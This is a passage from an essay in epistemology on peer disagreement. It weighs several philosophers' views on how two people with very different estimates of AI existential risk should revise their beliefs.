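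Vavova objects that King's principle, like the rule Christensen rejects, leads to scepticism about everything. She imagines Zelda, who disagrees with you about every subject. You have no independent reason to think that you judge better than Zelda, because you agree on nothing that could supply one. It would be absurd to give up all your beliefs for that reason. This seems a good objection to King's principle as a general rule, but it doesn't show that Nadia and Tom can ignore their disagreement. They agree on a great deal, and they have looked for a relevant difference between them without finding one.

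A stronger default would be to treat people as peers until you have evidence that they aren't. Tom would then count as an unconfirmed peer, someone Nadia treats as equally reliable although she has no good evidence that he is. Sherman examines a default of this kind for moral questions in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that, in our circumstances, we should regard other people as our moral peers, though she doesn't claim that everybody is one. When King pressed her, she conceded that this default might not always have applied but maintained that it does now. King suspected that there are exceptions today but didn't propose any. Sherman makes a tentative case against McGrath's view.

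If Nadia and Tom adopted this default for AI risk and gave each other equal weight, they would both end up at about 10% or 1.6%, depending on how they averaged. But the default needs support. A meteorology student can treat a stranger in her seminar as a peer because she has evidence that most students in the field are about equally reliable. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI researchers or superforecasters when the question is existential catastrophe.

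Chaturvedi and Kashyap's account of conciliationism says that peers should give some weight to each other's opinions when no independent evidence tells them apart. They are describing people who already judge each other equally likely to be right, so their account doesn't provide a default of this kind. Nadia could have no evidence that separates her from Tom without having judged that they are equally likely to be right.

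They also argue that a peer's disagreement matters because it is evidence that you may have made a mistake, not because the peer has a right to demand that you reconsider. Nadia should therefore give Tom's view the same weight whether she debates him or reads his article. She should also consider other people's views because, as Vavova notes, one dissenting peer may count for little if most of your other peers agree with you. Nadia can't decide how far to revise her estimate by comparing herself with one sceptic, particularly when the median published AI researcher gives a figure between hers and Tom's.

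Biro and Lampert take the least demanding view in *“Peer Disagreement” and Evidence of Evidence*. They argue that strict peers can't disagree, because two people with identical evidence and abilities, who use those abilities equally well, would reach the same conclusion. Real disagreements are between near-peers, who are only approximately alike. A near-peer's disagreement, they say, may be a reason to re-examine your belief, but it isn't evidence against it. Nadia and Tom should recheck their reasoning, and if they find no mistake, they can stay at 20% and 0.1%.

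This advice works well in a restaurant, where the diners can redo the sum with a calculator. It is less useful when the only check is to go over the same arguments again. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration spent weeks doing that, and their views stayed far apart.
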